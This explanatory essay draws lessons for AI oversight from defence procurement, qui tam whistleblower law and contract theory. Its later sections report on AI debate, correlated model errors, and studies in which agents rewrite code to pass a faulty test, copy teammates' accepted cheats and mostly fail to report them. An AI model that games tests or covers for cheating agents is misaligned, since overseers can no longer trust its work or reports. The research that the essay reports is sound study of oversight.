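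The Air Force then asked both companies to price about 2,000 engines over six years, assuming they won all, three-quarters, half or a quarter of the work. It also required an unusually strict warranty. Each company had to repair or replace any engine whose thrust fell below 98 percent of the promised level or whose fuel use rose above 105 percent of it. Each also had to guarantee a limit on how often mechanics would need to remove engines from aircraft.

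Pratt offered good terms only for the whole order. If the Air Force bought even one engine from GE, the price of Pratt's warranty rose to about three times what officials expected the repairs to cost. GE's warranty became cheaper as GE's share of the order fell.

GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984) found that splitting the order cost more than giving all of it to either company. GAO still judged the split reasonable, because the Air Force expected savings in later rounds, more responsive contractors and protection against a halt at one factory.

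The Air Force held a new contest each year. GE stayed ahead for three years, but Pratt won 55 percent of the 1988 order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pratt & Whitney No. 1 in Air Force Engine Orders*, and 64 percent of the basic engines for 1990, according to its *GE Beaten for Biggest Share of Jet Engine Business*. The overall split from 1985 to 1990 was 51 to 49 percent.

### Better engines and uncertain savings

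Both new engines were much more reliable than the old one. Camm gives these figures from 1986, when the engines were only just reaching squadrons:

| | Earlier F100 | GE's F110 | Pratt's improved F100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engine removals per 1,000 flight hours | 7.3 | 3.0–4.0 | 3.6–4.4 |
| Maintenance hours per flight hour | 8.5 | 3.3–4.3 | 4.0–4.6 |
| Support cost per flight hour | $585 | $215–315 | $285–345 |
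| Life of the hottest parts, in throttle cycles | 1,800 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

Competition does not explain all of this. The Air Force was already paying Pratt to make the F100 last longer, and some of that work went into the improved engine.

The effect on price is less clear. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Competition Saves Money and Increases Capability*, which used Air Force data, reported that the service paid much less per engine once competition began. Camm describes the price concessions as small and says nobody could offer quantitative evidence of what competition had achieved. The Air Force expected to save $3 billion, but Drewes reports that this estimate assumed it would buy 250 aircraft a year when the budget allowed for fewer than 160.

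### Pressure and comparison

A rival puts pressure on a supplier to do better and gives the buyer something to compare it with. Under that pressure, Pratt changed its managers, and both companies began to agree to small contract changes at no charge.

Even before GE had sold an engine, its test engine showed that the stalls could be fixed, which Pratt's demand for payment had left unclear. Comparing suppliers also revealed a difference in the price of spare parts. Pratt offered the Air Force a nozzle assembly for $2,469, and a small manufacturer in New York offered the same part for $1,395.

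The warranties were also useful mainly as a source of information. People who worked on the engines told Camm that the designs would have been the same without the warranties. But the warranties made each company show how reliable it expected its engine to be, because a company that exaggerated would have to pay for the repairs. The signal was imperfect, since Pratt's high price for a split order reflected its wish to win the whole order as well as its view of the engine.

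A losing rival may volunteer information too, as Virgin did when it challenged Britain's rail franchise decision. But rivals won't reveal information that both want to hide. GE and Pratt both earned money from spare parts, and both resisted fully using new methods for making engines last longer. The Air Force made progress because its own engine office understood those methods. Competition also became somewhat less effective when the companies realised that the Air Force would never drop either of them. Officials found GE less responsive after its early success.

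### Yardstick competition

A buyer can compare suppliers even if they never compete for the same customers. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) proposed paying a regulated monopoly according to the costs of identical firms elsewhere.

Suppose companies A and B supply water to two identical towns. Each spends £100 a year per household. Better maintenance would cut this to £94, but the regulator doesn't know that. If it pays each company its own costs, neither gains by improving. Suppose it instead pays each company what the other one spends:

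| | A receives | A spends | A's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither improves | £100 | £100 | £0 |
| Only A improves | £100 | £94 | £6 |
| Only B improves | £94 | £100 | −£6 |
| Both improve | £94 | £94 | £0 |

A is £6 better off if it improves, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore improve, and the regulator pays £94 without having worked out that £94 was possible. Real towns differ, but Shleifer shows that the method can allow for differences the regulator can observe. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, used a similar scheme, paying hospitals a set price for each type of diagnosis.

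The method fails if the companies collude. Suppose the regulator relies on reported costs, and both companies agree to report £120 per household while spending £94. Each makes £26 per household a year. Company A's report affects only B's payment, so A gains nothing by being honest. *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* (Chong and Huet, 2006) models two identical firms that face each other repeatedly, and finds that collusion is harder to sustain when the regulator rewards the firm that tells the truth. In this example, if A expects the arrangement to last five more years, the reward would have to make up for the £130 per household that A would lose by exposing it.

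It also fails if both companies honestly make the same mistake. Suppose both inspect their pipes with the same faulty instrument and miss corrosion that they should spend £20 a year repairing. Both report £94, and their agreement makes the figure look reliable.

### The F-35's cancelled second engine

The F-35, which the Pentagon expected to make up most of its fighter fleet, has only one type of engine, Pratt's F135. Congress required a competing engine in 1996, which GE and Rolls-Royce developed as the F136. The Pentagon stopped requesting money for the F136 in its 2007 budget, but Congress kept funding it until the 2011 budget. The Pentagon cancelled it in April 2011, after about $2.5 billion of spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program*.

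The Pentagon said it would need another $2.9 billion by 2016 before the two engines could compete. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2011) breaks this down into $1.5 billion for development and $1.4 billion for early purchases, tooling and support. GAO called the $2.9 billion a rough projection that could be too high, partly because it assumed four years of purchases without competition.

The dispute was really about how much competition would save in return. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an “Engine War”* (2009) reports three estimates of the saving needed to break even:

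- about 12 percent, according to GAO;
- 25 percent, according to the Pentagon's cost analysts;
- 40 percent on purchases alone, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the government.

The last two studies also concluded that a second engine was unlikely to pay for itself unless the companies competed for decades of maintenance work as well. The 1980s contest couldn't settle the matter, because nobody had reliably measured what it saved. The Pentagon's analysis slightly favoured one engine in 2007. A partial update in 2009 slightly favoured two, but the Pentagon never did a full update.

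Opponents had good practical arguments. Defense Secretary Robert Gates said that almost no customer would buy both engines, and the Navy and Marine Corps wanted only one type because ships have little room for spares. Supporters worried that a fault in a single engine could ground the whole fleet. The Congressional Research Service thought no one could calculate how likely that was.

In 2014 an engine caught fire before take-off, and the Pentagon grounded every F-35 for about two weeks. By the summer of 2021 more than 40 F-35s had no working engine because repairs had fallen behind. In *More Actions Needed to Explain Cost Growth and Support Engine Modernization Decision* (2023), GAO reported that the aircraft's electronics needed far more cooling than planners had expected. The engine had to work harder to provide it, which would add an estimated $38 billion to maintenance costs. That year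 the Pentagon chose to have Pratt upgrade the F135 engine rather than develop a new engine that GE had been testing.

A second engine would probably have helped with the grounding and the repair backlog, but it's much less certain that it would have avoided the cooling problem. The F136 had to fit the same aircraft without modification, so it would have faced the same demand for cooling. Comparing two suppliers can mislead when both work from the same mistaken specification.

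### Two different spacecraft

NASA bought more variety when it hired both Boeing and SpaceX in 2014 to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. The two companies built different capsules that launch on different rockets. SpaceX has carried crews since 2020. Boeing's Starliner first carried astronauts in June 2024, but several thrusters failed on the way to the station. NASA sent the capsule back empty, and its two astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

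The second supplier was valuable because its capsule didn't share Starliner's thrusters. But wanting two suppliers can also affect a buyer's judgement. In February 2026 NASA classified the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said the aim of keeping two providers had influenced engineering and operational decisions. NASA had already cut Boeing's order from six missions to four and decided that Starliner's next flight would carry only cargo.

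### Debate between AI models

The best-known AI version of a contest between rivals is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Because the developer rewards the winner in training, each debater has the same reason as a losing bidder to expose its opponent's mistakes, and the hope is that refuting a lie is easier than defending one.

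Early results were encouraging on one type of task. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without help. For weaker AI judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent. But the debaters could quote the story, and a program verified the quotations. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tried tasks in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate helped in only some cases.

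In 2025, researchers tested debate with judges who were harder to persuade and with larger gaps in ability. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Salman Rahman and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19, on which many of them already held strong views. Debate made their judgements about 10 percent more accurate overall than advice from a single AI model did. The gain was 15.2 percent for people with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7 percent for sceptics, who were more likely to start out wrong.

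*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, estimated how often oversight succeeds when the supervisor is much weaker than the system it supervises. They measured the gap with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. At a gap of 400 points, where the weaker side would normally win about one contest in eleven, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in debate, but only 10 percent of the time when the supervisor had to find a flaw that the stronger system had planted in computer code. Debate did best of the four methods they tested, but a supervisor who is misled nearly half the time can't safely rely on it.

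The debaters' confidence is little help to the judge. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), Pradyumna Shyama Prasad and Minh Nhat Nguyen had models privately estimate their chances of winning during 60 debates. The average estimate rose from 73 percent at the start to 83 percent by the last round, although only one side can win each debate. The models lost nothing by overrating themselves, unlike an engine maker, which had to pay under the warranty if it overrated its product.

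Two debaters can also miss the same mistake, because they are usually copies of one model and share its blind spots. They might also cooperate against the judge. A debater can build an argument with so many steps that neither side can find the faulty one. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) proved that a different set of rules lets an honest debater win without needing much more computing power than its opponent. But the proof assumes that the answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities assigned to each step, which may not hold for real research questions.

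### How often different models make the same mistake

A supervisor can avoid some of these problems by comparing models from different developers, as NASA did with spacecraft. This works only if the models make different mistakes, and researchers have measured how often they do.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but the most accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when different companies built them.

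Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models get more capable, and that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for how good those models are.

Some of the overlap may be harmless, because test questions sometimes have wrong official answers, and two models that agree on the right one would then count as sharing an error. Both studies also used models that newer ones have overtaken, and multiple-choice questions are very different from week-long projects. But developers train their models on much of the same text and use similar methods, which is good reason to expect real overlap.

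Suppose an agent answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 100 wrong. A second model also gets 100 wrong, including 40 of the same questions, because some questions are hard for both. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those 40, comparing their answers misses 24 of the agent's mistakes and catches the other 76. It also raises 60 false alarms, on questions that only the second model got wrong. A supervisor therefore has 136 disagreements to settle, and in 16 of them neither model is right.

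The best checker may therefore not be the most accurate model available. Before relying on a second model, a supervisor can give it and the agent the same tasks with known answers and count how many of the agent's mistakes it repeats. A slightly weaker model that repeats 10 of them is a better check than a stronger one that repeats 24, provided the weaker model doesn't raise too many false alarms. The test can't cover tasks whose answers nobody knows, and the supervisor has to repeat it whenever either developer releases a new model.

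## The False Claims Act, 1863 to 2026: paying insiders to disclose

A company's staff can see its books, which rival suppliers rarely can, and they often know about a fraud long before an outsider could suspect it. But they can lose their jobs for speaking up. The False Claims Act, a US federal law, rewards them for doing so by letting a private person sue a company that has cheated the federal government and keep a share of whatever the government recovers. Lawyers call this a qui tam suit, from a Latin phrase about someone who sues for the king as well as for himself.

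### How a qui tam suit works

Suppose a billing clerk discovers that a clinic has charged Medicare $2 million for treatments it never gave. Under the rules that Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, describes, a suit would go like this:

1. The clerk hires a lawyer and files the complaint under seal, which means that the government sees it but the clinic and the public do not. The seal lasts at least 60 days, and a judge can extend it, so officials can investigate before the clinic knows.
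2. The government decides whether to join. If it does, it takes charge of the case. If it declines, the clerk can carry on without it.
3. If the clinic loses, it owes three times the government's loss, or $6 million, plus a penalty for each false bill.
4. The clerk gets 15 to 25 percent if the government joined, and 25 to 30 percent if it didn't. Ignoring the penalties, that is $900,000 to $1.5 million with the government's help and $1.5 million to $1.8 million without it.

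If the clinic fires the clerk, she can also sue over the firing. She has to show that she was trying to stop the fraud or preparing a suit, that the clinic knew what she was doing, and that it fired her because of it.

As with defective pricing, the penalty deters fraud only if the company is likely enough to get caught. Triple damages alone won't deter a company that thinks its chance of getting caught is below one in three, but an employee who might report the fraud can raise that chance.

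### Suits before and after 1986

Congress passed the Act in 1863, when Civil War profiteers were "effectively robbing the public purse", as Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* puts it. The original law doubled the damages and gave half of the proceeds to the person who sued. By the 1940s some people were copying their complaints from the government's own criminal indictments, so officials learned nothing new from these suits.

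In 1943 Congress barred suits based on information the government already had. It also cut the reward to at most 10 percent if the government took over the case and 25 percent if it didn't. Suits became rare. The bar stopped people who copied their claims from government information, but it also blocked people who had reported the fraud to the government themselves. In 1984 a federal appeals court threw out Wisconsin's suit over a Medicaid fraud the state had uncovered, because the state had already told federal officials about it.

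Congress loosened the bar in 1986, raised the reward, tripled the damages and added the protection against retaliation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics* show what happened to the number of new qui tam suits, by the part of government that was allegedly cheated:

| Fiscal year | Defence | Health | Other | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1987 | 21 | 3 | 7 | 31 |
| 1997 | 79 | 269 | 200 | 548 |
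| 2023 | 40 | 348 | 324 | 712 |
| 2025 | 41 | 458 | 798 | 1,297 |

This history is suggestive, but it's a poor experiment. Congress changed both the reward and the bar in 1943 and again in 1986, so nobody can tell which mattered more. Most of the growth also came years after 1986, while the reward percentages stayed the same. Federal health spending grew over that period, and employees and their lawyers presumably needed time to learn what the law offered.

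Defence fraud was the Act's main target at first, but of the $85.7 billion in settlements and judgments since 1986, about 70 percent came from health cases and 9 percent from defence. Qui tam suits account for $61 billion of the total, and the people who brought them have received almost $10 billion.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* calls that year's total the highest ever, but the total includes money the government had not collected. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that it includes a $1.6 billion judgment against the drug company Janssen that was still on appeal. Without that judgment, the 2025 total would be lower than the 2014 total.

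### Who finds fraud, and whether rewards help

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, filtered out those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles per case. Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds, more than auditors (10 percent) or the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets (7 percent). Employees often come across fraud in their ordinary work, without having to look for it as an outside investigator would.

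To test whether rewards lead employees to expose fraud, Dyck and colleagues compared health care with other industries. Health-care companies get much of their revenue from the government, so their employees are more likely to qualify for a reward under the Act. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent elsewhere, and the gap remained after the researchers controlled for other measurable differences between industries. An earlier version of the paper (Dyck et al., 2007) reported that rewards helped detection without producing more frivolous suits.

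Health-care workers could still differ from other employees in ways the researchers did not measure. A nurse who sees a patient harmed may speak up without thinking about money. The sample also contains only frauds that came to light, so it can't show how many employees stayed silent.

Of the employees who gave their names, 82 percent said their company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. People in the sample who won qui tam suits collected $46.7 million on average, but these were very large cases. Many of the whistleblowers said they wouldn't blow the whistle again.

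Leder-Luis estimated how much money a successful suit saves after the fraud stops. The study covered four groups of lawsuits over Medicare billing, involving hundreds of defendants. For each group, Leder-Luis compared spending on the type of treatment in dispute with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other treatments on which spending had followed a similar path before the suits. The gap that opened afterwards is an estimate of the spending that the suits prevented.

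Over five years the gap was $18.9 billion, after subtracting any increase in spending on substitute treatments. The settlements were worth $1.9 billion. For comparison, Leder-Luis estimated that the federal government spent less than $108.5 million on all whistleblower cases in 2018.

These were some of the largest successful cases, so the average suit probably prevents much less. The estimate also takes the Act as given, so it can't show what would happen without it. Doctors might have stopped giving some useful treatments along with the fraudulent ones, although Leder-Luis checked this for one spinal procedure and found no sign that patients suffered. Still, deterrence looks like the main benefit of the Act. Recoveries in 2025 were only about 0.076 percent of federal spending, according to Mendoza's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*.

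### Weak suits, delay and settlements

Leder-Luis also explains why the people who sue will sometimes bring the wrong cases. They weigh their own expected reward against their own costs, and these differ from the public's benefits and costs.

Suppose a suit has a 5 percent chance of recovering $20 million. The person who brings it would receive $250,000 on average with a 25 percent share, so a lawyer might reasonably spend $200,000 on it. But the accused company may spend $3 million defending itself, and officials have to investigate too. Conversely, a small fraud might never lead to a suit because the reward would not pay for a lawyer, even if the fraud would cost the government $100,000 a year for another decade.

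The government declines to join most qui tam suits, and the suits it declines have produced only 13 percent of the money from qui tam cases. Many were probably weak, but it's also harder to win without the government's lawyers and investigators. A refusal to join doesn't prove that a suit is worthless. In 2022, declined suits brought in $1.2 billion, compared with $807 million from those the government had joined or otherwise pursued.

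Weak cases can last a long time. In 2025 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed one that the government had declined to join. The suit ran for six and a half years before the government asked a judge to dismiss it.

Most successful suits end in a settlement, and the Justice Department notes that the claims in its 2025 cases are allegations only, unless it says otherwise. A company that sees a one in five chance of losing $30 million has reason to pay $6 million even if it did nothing wrong. The government gets its money but may never learn whether the accusation was true. A settlement is therefore worth less than its dollar amount to a buyer who wants to know which suppliers to trust.

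### Can a private person sue for the government?

Companies have also argued that the qui tam rules are unconstitutional. In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor in Florida, accused her employer and related companies of giving Medicare false diagnosis codes to collect higher payments. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024. The judge reasoned that someone who enforces the law for the United States is a government officer, and that the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president to appoint such officers.

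On September 1, 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Florida and two neighbouring states, reversed that ruling. Its opinion, reproduced in LAW.co's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026), holds that an officer must occupy a continuing position. A person who brings a qui tam suit doesn't, because the role lasts for one case, pays once and only if the case succeeds, and can't pass to a successor. Four other appeals courts had already rejected the same challenge.

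The court left two further arguments for the trial judge. One is that the president has too little control over these private suits to ensure that the law is faithfully executed. The other is that the Constitution gives only the president the power to bring them. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reports that related challenges were pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, has filed briefs asking the Fifth Circuit to strike down the rules that allow these suits. According to Hockeimer, Legendy and colleagues (2026), three sitting Supreme Court justices have expressed strong scepticism about those rules, so the question may well reach the Supreme Court.

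On November 13, the Fifth Circuit clarified how much control the government has over these suits when it ruled on a case about Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. Brook Jackson had worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, a company that ran three of the vaccine's trial sites. She told her supervisors and then the Food and Drug Administration that the sites were breaking the rules, and Ventavia fired her the day she contacted the agency. Jackson sued in January 2021. The government declined to join the suit, then joined later to end it. It argued that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden its agencies.

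The court upheld the dismissal. Judge Willett (2026) wrote in the court's opinion that "the claims remain the Government's to control." The Supreme Court had said in 2023 that judges should grant government requests for dismissal in all but the most exceptional cases. This power lets officials have weak suits dismissed and helps answer the complaint that the president can't control them. But it also means an insider can't force the government to pursue a fraud that officials would rather leave alone.

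The Fifth Circuit also upheld the dismissal of Jackson's retaliation claim. The trial judge had found that her complaint didn't adequately show that she had done anything the Act protects or that Ventavia knew about it. Someone who reports safety problems to a regulator, as Jackson did, may not make it clear enough that she is reporting fraud against the government.

### Protection for people who work at AI companies

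An engineer at an AI company may know that a safety test failed, or that managers left a result out of a public report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports. The protection doesn't cover everyone who might notice a problem, such as a salesperson who hears a customer being misled about a test.

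Senator Charles Grassley, who led the 1986 revival of the False Claims Act, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025. It would protect staff who report AI security weaknesses or violations to federal officials, Congress or their managers.

Neither measure pays anyone for a report, and some evidence suggests that protection alone does little. Congress gave employees of listed companies new protection in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, but Dyck and colleagues found no sign that employees exposed more frauds afterwards. Although their data end in 2004, which is early to judge a new law, the finding is a reason not to expect much from SB 53's protections.

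The Act's rewards would be hard to copy for AI. They come out of money that a company took from the government, and a dangerous AI model may not have cost the government anything. The obvious substitute is a share of a fine, but SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Thirty percent of that is $300,000, which may not tempt a senior AI researcher who could lose a much larger salary.

Employees can be rewarded for reporting an AI company when its conduct also breaks an older law. If a developer told the Pentagon that a model had passed security tests it had failed, an employee could bring a qui tam suit over the payments. If the developer misled investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission could pay an employee for reporting it. According to Chicago Booth, the Commission paid 214 people more than $1.1 billion in the first ten years of its reward programme. These laws cover lies to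 particular buyers and investors, but a developer can put the public at serious risk without lying to either.

### Do AI agents report one another?

AI agents that work in teams can be insiders too. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested whether such agents would report a teammate. The researchers put agents in teams and, as in ImpossibleBench, gave each one a programming task in which one test contradicted the instructions. For example, the instructions asked for the standard leap-year rule, but the test expected 1900 to be a leap year. In 140 of the teams, a scripted teammate then announced in the team chat that it had written the expected answer into its code and that "everyone does it".

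Whether an agent told the user about this depended mostly on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in about 87 to 97 percent of their final reports, and the other five models did so in 0 to 20 percent. One of these, GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the chat and so had nothing to report. The overall rate was 31 percent when agents were told that a human auditor would read the chat and 29 percent when they were not, a difference that could be due to chance.

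The test made reporting easy, because the teammate had confessed and every agent had to write a report for the user anyway. Real misconduct is usually harder to spot. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real incident in 2026, involving a swarm of agents, in which there was no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

The two Claude models that reported their teammate never cheated themselves. The other five all cheated, most of them in the great majority of cases. An agent that has used the same trick would draw attention to its own conduct by reporting it. A supervisor can't count on such agents to report each other, but could add an agent from a model with a good record of reporting.

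Human insiders are valuable because they see files that investigators can't, but a supervisor with full logs already has access to what the agents do. The added agent would be useful mainly because it reads and understands more of the work than a person has time to.

### When exposure spreads the cheating

Seeing a teammate cheat can also teach an agent to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. These agents too had to solve programming problems with a faulty test. Their instructions forbade cheating and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

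Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, which labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5, again the exception, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, although reporting the test isn't the same as reporting the teammate.

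Catching a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The next agent could see the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 34 percent of these agents cheated. When a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell only from 96 to 68 percent.

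Vaid suggests two reasons. Agents seem to treat an "accepted" label as permission, and some cited it in their reasoning. The record also contains working code that shows agents how to pass a test that every honest solution fails, which would explain why they copied even rejected cheats.

Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they spoke up early. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat about the faulty test and the rule against cheating, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record had not yet labelled the cheat, but 82 percent did if the record already labelled it as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, cheating reached 12 percent after three rounds with warnings and 30 percent without them.

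The programming tasks were narrow, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the rates may be very different in ordinary use. But the results suggest a new purpose for the seal on a qui tam complaint. In court, the seal keeps the accused from learning of the investigation. In a team of agents, a private report could also keep the other agents from learning how to cheat. A public warning could then describe the fault without including the code. Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat from the record stops the copying, which would be worth testing before anyone relies on it.

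### Paying agents to report, and where they should report to

Neither study offered agents a reward for reporting. A developer could add one in training, but a model rewarded for every report would learn to report harmless things, or to encourage a teammate to cheat and then report the cheating. The False Claims Act guards against both by paying only when a case recovers money and by letting a judge cut the share of anyone who planned the fraud. A developer could likewise reward only reports that someone has confirmed. This is practical when a report points to a line of code, but much less so when it alleges that a teammate deliberately did poor research.

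The agents in these tests could also report to a user who had done nothing wrong. People use the False Claims Act because the wrongdoer is often their employer, and an AI agent could also end up working for a company that is committing fraud. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that whistleblowing by AI agents must be protected and perhaps required. Under the definition it uses, a whistleblower reports to an outside body that can correct the wrong.

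An agent would often be badly placed to make that decision. It may see only a small part of a company's business, and it may not know whether what it sees is real. When Claude models attacked real companies during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, one of them kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. An agent that made the opposite mistake and took a test for a real crime could send a false accusation to the police, and thousands of copies of the model in similar tests could send thousands of false accusations.

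## The menu of contracts: incentive theory in procurement and AI alignment

Rewards for insiders work because someone at the company is willing to give its secrets away. A buyer can sometimes get the company itself to reveal a secret by offering it a choice of contracts and seeing which one it picks. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole worked out how to design such a choice in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the background paper for Tirole's Nobel prize in economics, explains the theory and the research that followed.

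### A contractor with a hidden cost

In the theory, a contractor's final cost equals its base cost minus its effort. The base cost is what the job would cost if the contractor made no attempt to save money. The contractor knows its base cost and chooses its effort, but the buyer sees only the final cost. Saving money is hard work for the contractor's managers, and the burden of an effort *e* is *e*²/2, so each further saving is harder than the one before.

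Suppose the base cost is either 10 or 10.5, in millions of dollars, with equal probability. The buyer needs the job done in either case and wants to pay as little as possible on average. When the contractor's effort is *e*, a little more effort saves 1 per unit and costs the contractor *e* per unit. More effort is therefore worthwhile until *e* = 1, where the contractor's total cost of effort is 0.5.

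- If the buyer knew the base cost, it could demand an effort of 1 and pay 9.5 to an efficient contractor or 10 to an inefficient one. The average is 9.75.
- If the buyer reimburses all costs, neither contractor makes any effort. The buyer pays 10 or 10.5, which averages 10.25.
- If the buyer offers a single fixed price, it has to offer 10, or an inefficient contractor would refuse. An efficient contractor then makes a profit of 0.5. This profit is an information rent, the extra payment an agent obtains because the principal cannot see its true costs or ability.

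The buyer can do better than 10 by offering two contracts. Contract A pays a fixed price of 9.625. Contract B reimburses costs up to 10 and adds a fee of 0.125. Each contractor's profit is the payment minus its final cost and the cost of its effort:

| | Contract A | Contract B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficient (base cost 10) | 9.625 − 9 − 0.5 = 0.125 | 10.125 − 10 − 0 = 0.125 |
| Inefficient (base cost 10.5) | 9.625 − 9.5 − 0.5 = −0.375 | 10.125 − 10 − 0.125 = 0 |

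The inefficient contractor would lose money on contract A, so it picks B and makes an effort of 0.5. The efficient contractor does equally well on either, but the buyer can add a dollar to contract A so that this contractor prefers it and makes an effort of 1. The buyer pays 9.875 on average, halfway between the single fixed price and the full-information figure.

To see why contract B asks for an effort of only 0.5, let *e* be the effort it requires of an inefficient contractor. The buyer then has to pay 10.5 − *e* + *e*²/2. An efficient contractor that took the same contract could reach the same final cost with 0.5 less effort, which would leave it a profit of

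*e*²/2 − (*e* − 0.5)²/2 = 0.5*e* − 0.125

The buyer has to leave an efficient contractor at least this much on contract A. Raising *e* therefore costs the buyer 0.5 per unit in rent if the contractor is efficient, and saves 1 − *e* per unit if it is inefficient. The two cases are equally likely, so the buyer does best where 1 − *e* = 0.5, which gives *e* = 0.5 and a rent of 0.125.

The buyer deliberately accepts some waste. An inefficient contractor could cut its final cost to 9.5, but contract B lets it spend 10, because a contract that paid for more effort would also be more tempting to an efficient contractor. A high final cost therefore doesn't always mean the contract is bad.

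Laffont and Tirole's version allows for a range of base costs. The contractor announces the cost it expects and receives a lump sum, and the buyer pays a share of any overrun. The most efficient contractor gets a fixed price, and less efficient ones bear a smaller share of their overruns. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also reports William Rogerson's finding that, under certain assumptions, a simple choice between a fixed price and full cost reimbursement achieves at least three-quarters of the benefit of the best menu.

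### What this buyer already knows

Laffont and Tirole assume the buyer knows a lot about the contractor. In the example, it doesn't know which base cost is the true one, but it knows both possibilities, the odds of each, and how hard it is to save money. If it gets one of these wrong, the menu can fail. Suppose an inefficient contractor's base cost is really 10.6. Earning the fee of 0.125 on contract B would then take an effort of 0.6, which costs the contractor 0.18. It would turn down both contracts, leaving the buyer with nobody to do the job.

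The example also assumes that the buyer can tell whether the finished work is good. When buyers discover poor quality only later, a fixed price encourages the contractor to save money by doing worse work. Laffont and Tirole showed that the buyer should then use weaker incentives to cut costs. The menu therefore solves only the easier part of supervising AI agents, because the main difficulty is usually judging the finished work.

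### The ratchet effect

Suppose the buyer needs the same job done again next year and can't commit now to next year's terms. An efficient contractor that picks contract A reveals that its base cost is 10, so next year the buyer will offer it only 9.5, which leaves it no profit. If it picks contract B, the buyer will think its base cost is 10.5 and offer it 10, which leaves it a profit of 0.5. Over the two years, it earns 0.125 by revealing its base cost and 0.625 by hiding it.

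An agent that does well faces a tougher target next time, so it has a reason to underperform. Economists call this the ratchet effect and first studied it in centrally planned economies.

If the buyer made up the difference by raising contract A's price by 0.5, to 10.125, an inefficient contractor could take contract A, make a profit of 0.125, and refuse the job next year. Laffont and Tirole proved that when there is a continuous range of base costs and the buyer can't make commitments, no first-year contract will get every contractor to reveal its true cost. A buyer may do better by limiting what it learns. For example, a regulator can promise to review prices only every few years so that a company has time to profit from its savings, though this works only if the company believes the promise.

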